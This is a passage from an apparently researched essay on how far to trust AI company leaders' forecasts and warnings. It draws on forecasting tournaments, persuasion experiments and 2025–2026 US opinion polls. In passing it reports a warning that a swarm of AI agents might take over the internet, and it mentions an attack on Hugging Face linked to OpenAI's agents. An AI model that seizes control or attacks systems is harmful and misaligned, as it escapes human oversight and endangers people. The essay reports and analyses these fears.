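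*AI 2027* is a scenario about an invented company, and Kokotajlo himself said in late 2025 that the real world was moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario. METR's estimate of a doubling suggests that real progress was roughly on the scenario's schedule a year later, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that progress was well behind or ahead.

### Forecasters without a stake

Hassabis's forecast about mathematics is especially useful because outsiders were considering the same question. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. In August and September 2025, experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters,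 who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave similar answers.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's statement that his team was close to a solution, while those who gave low ones generally didn't mention it or dismissed what companies say. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The president was wrong, despite having no AI to sell. Hassabis was nearly right, although a rival reached a solution first, and people who ignored him because of his large commercial interest made worse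 forecasts as a result.

Some of the low forecasts were more reasonable than they look. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many panellists thought this delay made the earlier dates almost impossible, so they may not have underestimated the technology as much as it seems. The delay doesn't explain the forecast of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. They thought it would be 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a problem of this kind.

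Outsiders had made a similar mistake before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity for a forecasting tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

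A listener who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should have trusted the experts more after the Olympiad. The likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3) would raise the listener's confidence in the experts from 50% to 79%.

But the experts expected too much progress in other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, again by more than superforecasters did. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists expect technology to advance quickly, and AI did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

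Insiders had no monopoly on good forecasts of AI progress either. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI the year before, put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has never worked at a frontier company, had said at least 16%. Both were too low, but Yudkowsky was less wrong. (One question is hardly enough to rank two forecasters.)

LEAP's experts have continued to underestimate AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 33% on a test of difficult programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before they had finished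 answering, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

These repeated errors in one direction are good evidence that company leaders were right to expect faster progress than most outsiders did. The leaders' own dates can still be wrong, as Musk's record shows. In 2024, the most accurate forecast would have been that AI would advance faster than the superforecasters expected but more slowly than Musk predicted.

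### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who foresaw how capable AI would become were not necessarily right about the danger. Their success should worry someone who was calm because they expected slower progress more than someone who was calm because they thought capable AI would be safe.

Suppose that in 2023 Anna and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. Anna thought there was only a 5% chance that AI would become powerful enough to cause one, but a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did. Ben thought there was an 80% chance that AI would become that powerful, but only a 1.25% chance of catastrophe if it did. If AI does become that powerful, Anna should raise her estimate to 20%, but Ben should raise his only to 1.25%. The insiders' success therefore refutes Anna's reason for thinking a catastrophe unlikely, but has little bearing on Ben's, which was that even powerful AI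 probably wouldn't cause one.

The 2022 tournament also provides little evidence that people who forecast AI progress well can forecast extinction well. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had been settled and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The test was weak, though, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and many concerned slow trends or unlikely events. Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the typical participant.

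Insiders have also made forecasts about harm, which are more relevant than forecasts about programming. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and disinformation. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People later used better models for both purposes, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but expected it too early.

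In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons. This supports his forecast about models' capabilities, but no large-scale attack of this kind is known to have happened in those three years.

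Amodei could still have been right even though no attack has occurred, because he was forecasting an ability, and the safeguards may have stopped some people from using it. Warnings are harder to score than other forecasts because a successful warning leads people to prevent what it describes. But someone who was wrong could make the same excuse, so listeners need separate evidence that the safeguards mattered, such as records of serious attempts they blocked.

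In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within 6–12 months, which means by some point between March and September 2027. He gave no probability. If he meant 20%, a sceptic says 1%, and a listener trusts them equally, a year without a takeover should lower the listener's confidence in Amodei only from 50% to about 45%, while a takeover should raise it to about 95%.

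## How audiences judge speakers with something to gain

Most people who hear Amodei warn about a swarm of AI agents will react partly to Amodei himself, including what they think he stands to gain, and few will work out a likelihood ratio. Decades of experiments by psychologists and economists suggest that listeners usually adjust for a speaker's interests in the right direction, but often by too little.

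### Speakers who argue against themselves

For *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview about the criminal courts. They told some readers that the speaker was Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted drug dealer, and others that he was a respected public official. The speaker wanted more lenient courts in one version and stricter courts in another.

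When Napolitano asked for leniency, he failed to persuade readers, whose views moved slightly in the opposite direction. When he asked for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. Readers evidently found a statement more believable when it went against the speaker's interest, even if they had good reason to dislike him.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken extended this to speakers who defy other expectations. Students at the University of Massachusetts read a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The students found the speech less biased and more persuasive if they thought the politician had a business background, or was talking to the company's supporters, than if they thought the politician was an environmentalist talking to other environmentalists.

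Eagly and colleagues distinguished two biases a listener might suspect in a speaker. *Knowledge bias* means the speaker's background has given them a lopsided view of the facts, as could happen to an AI researcher who has spent years among worried colleagues. *Reporting bias* means the speaker knows the facts but tells the audience what it wants to hear, as an executive trying to attract investors might.

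Listeners' expectations can also mislead them. Someone who doesn't know that securities law encourages companies to disclose every risk may be too impressed that Anthropic's listing documents mention existential risk.

In both experiments the speaker's bias was easy to guess, since people expect a drug dealer to want lenient courts. But people disagree about whether alarm helps or hurts an AI company, so one reader may take Amodei's warning as an admission against his company's interest and another as a sales pitch. The experiments also could not show whether readers had changed their minds by the right amount, because nobody knows how strict courts should be.

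### Admitting a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Students saw several jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for estimating their value accurately. Each received advice from another student, who had examined the jars up close.

Cain and colleagues paid some advisers according to how accurate the listener's estimate was and the rest according to how high it was. They told only some of the listeners about the payments for high estimates.

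| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's average suggestion | Listener's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| From a high estimate, without the listener knowing | $20 | $17 |
| From a high estimate, with the listener knowing | $24 | $18 |

Disclosing the adviser's conflict of interest made listeners more suspicious. Their estimates were $6 below the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3 when they didn't. But advisers also raised their suggestions by $4 after disclosure, so listeners ended up with higher estimates than they did without it. As a result, listeners earned less and their advisers earned more.

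The table also shows roughly how far listeners under-discounted the conflicted advice. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $8 more than advisers paid for accuracy. Listeners went $2 below even honest advice, and they subtracted only $4 more for the conflict, about half of what they needed to.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can exaggerate more to make up for it. Disclosure may also make exaggeration feel more acceptable, because the listener has been warned.

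The findings are not a reason for AI executives to keep quiet about their shares, because the student advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, whereas journalists can find what an executive said years ago. The listeners' main difficulty was that they knew the direction of the advisers' bias but not its size. People who learn that an Anthropic employee owns $10 million in shares are worse off, since they may not know the direction either.

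### Scientists who recommend policies

Many academics also campaign for particular policies, and some scientists worry that this makes the public trust them less. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* by showing 1,235 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to urging a specific policy.

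Readers found the scientist about equally credible whether he reported a finding, called for action on climate change in general, or urged limits on emissions from coal power stations. He lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the posts affected trust in climate scientists as a group.

This is fairly good news for an academic who wants to support an AI law, although the nuclear result suggests the choice of law matters. The finding is harder to apply to company executives, because Kotcher's scientist had no obvious way to profit from a limit on coal emissions, while Amodei's shares could gain or lose billions of dollars in value from the rules he recommends.

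### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only whether a warning about AI comes from a chief executive, a former employee or an academic, though two studies come fairly close.

In the survey of AI experts described earlier, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts. One was by Stuart Russell, an academic who wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher. Russell's text summarized fears about alignment, whereas Aschenbrenner's was a vivid scenario of the near future, so any difference in readers' reactions could be due to the text rather than its author. Only about 28 people read each text.

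Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments, and rated how credible it was. With roughly 100 readers per source, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. It also compared institutions, so it can't show whether someone becomes more believable by leaving a company.

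A better experiment would show each participant one short statement, randomly attributed to a current chief executive, a current safety researcher, a former employee who gave up shares, a former employee who joined a competitor, or an academic with no ties to the industry. Half the participants would read a warning and half a reassurance, because people who are simply impressed by chief executives would believe either. Participants would also say what they think the speaker stands to gain, because researchers can't take that for granted as they could with a drug dealer.

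The researchers could then check whether people discount the speaker sensibly by their own standards. Participants would estimate the probability that the danger is real before and after reading the statement. They would also estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if the danger were real, and how likely if it weren't. If those answers imply a likelihood ratio of 1.5, like the consultant's in the earlier table, an estimate of 10% should rise to about 14%, and someone whose estimate rises to 30% has discounted the speaker too little.

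The experiment would need about 16,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 45% and 50% of readers believing a statement, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, and five speakers and two statements make ten groups. That is large for an experiment, but Anthropic has surveyed more than three times as many people.

### Whom Americans trust

For *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Of these, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local governments, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

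Anthropic had an obvious reason not to publish such an embarrassing figure, which makes the figure more believable. The company was promoting its own proposals for regulation, so other results were more convenient, such as the 71% who wanted government involved in AI. But other pollsters have found a similar lack of trust. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, found that 3% of American adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none.

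People think AI companies have good aims as well as selfish ones. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults between May 13 and 15 whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. It found that 78% said yes to "give themselves more power" and 78% to "replace human workers with AI", but 71% also said yes to making scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making tasks easier for people.

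Only a minority of people think AI leaders' warnings are fake. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between September 13 and 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". That goes a little too far, because someone can think Amodei is sincere but wrong. Both poll answers can also be true at once, since an executive can believe a warning and profit from it.

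### Fear without trust

Many Americans share the fear that AI companies' staff express. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it.

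Since 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 47% must have been both. (The overlap would be that small only if everyone who lacked one of these attitudes had the other.)

People can easily hold these attitudes together. If a neighbour warns you that their dog bites, you can believe them without trusting them to walk it off the lead. In its survey, Anthropic asked about who should make decisions, not whose statements are true. Distrust can also increase fear, because someone who thinks a company is careless has more reason to fear what it is building.

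People may also fear AI for reasons unrelated to what insiders say. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone in the first group could easily count the companies' leaders among those humans. Fiction also plays a part. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which people who heard about the attack on Hugging Face brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

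The fear may not be very strong. The wording "could potentially threaten" is weak enough that a person who puts the risk at 1% could honestly call themselves somewhat concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people.

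More people seem to agree that AI development should slow down than agree on why. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted between September 24 and 28 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. People could think AI is developing too quickly because they worry about their jobs or because they worry about extinction.

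### Did one resignation change people's minds?

The Politico and Quinnipiac results came out within weeks of Coxon's resignation, so people may assume they are connected. Landymore mentions the resignation while describing the Politico poll, and a reader could easily get the impression that the resignation frightened people, though Landymore doesn't quite say so.

A poll taken once can't show that anything changed. Public First questioned people five to seven days after Coxon's thread, within three days of Amodei's first essay on pacing, and less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Any of these events, or the films, could have alarmed people.

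Polls that repeat a question show that opinion had already become more negative before September. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares annual surveys, and Semafor covered the latest results in July. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks how many people feel angry about AI. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the figures from before September for Quinnipiac's question about daily life.

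| Opinion | Earlier | Last poll before the resignation | After the resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 | No comparable figure |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 | No comparable figure |

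Of these questions, only Quinnipiac's has a result from after the resignation, and the figure barely changed. But the question is about daily life, and Coxon was warning about extinction, so his thread could have made people more afraid of extinction without affecting their answers.

Comparing polls that asked different questions cannot reliably fill the gap. In Jain's poll, 27% of registered voters called extinction likely. Three months later, 37% of adults in the Politico poll called AI's destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. The ten-point difference does not establish a rise, because the polls questioned different populations and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might call it a significant risk without calling it likely.

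The thread would also have needed a very large effect to show up in a national poll. Suppose 30% of adults were not yet worried about extinction, a fifth of them heard about Coxon, and he persuaded one in ten of those who did. National opinion would then move by 0.6 percentage points. AP-NORC's poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so it could not detect a change that small.

The Hugging Face attack may have been more important. Engagious had expected to win people's attention with familiar concerns about AI and then move on to catastrophic risks. In focus groups in August, before Coxon had posted anything, its researchers found that they also needed a real example of harm to make those risks plausible, and that mentioning the attack helped considerably. But the script that added the attack also added an open acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and people may have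 responded partly to that frankness.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be a better way to measure a shift, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania does this. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that it questioned 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in the previous round in February and March. If the center asks them the same questions again, it could show how many of them changed their minds over the autumn, but not whether Coxon, Amodei or the news about OpenAI's agents changed them. Comparing people who remember the thread with everyone else wouldn't show the cause either, because those who remember it were probably more interested in AI to begin with. To test the thread's effect, researchers would have to find people who had missed it and show it to a random half of them.
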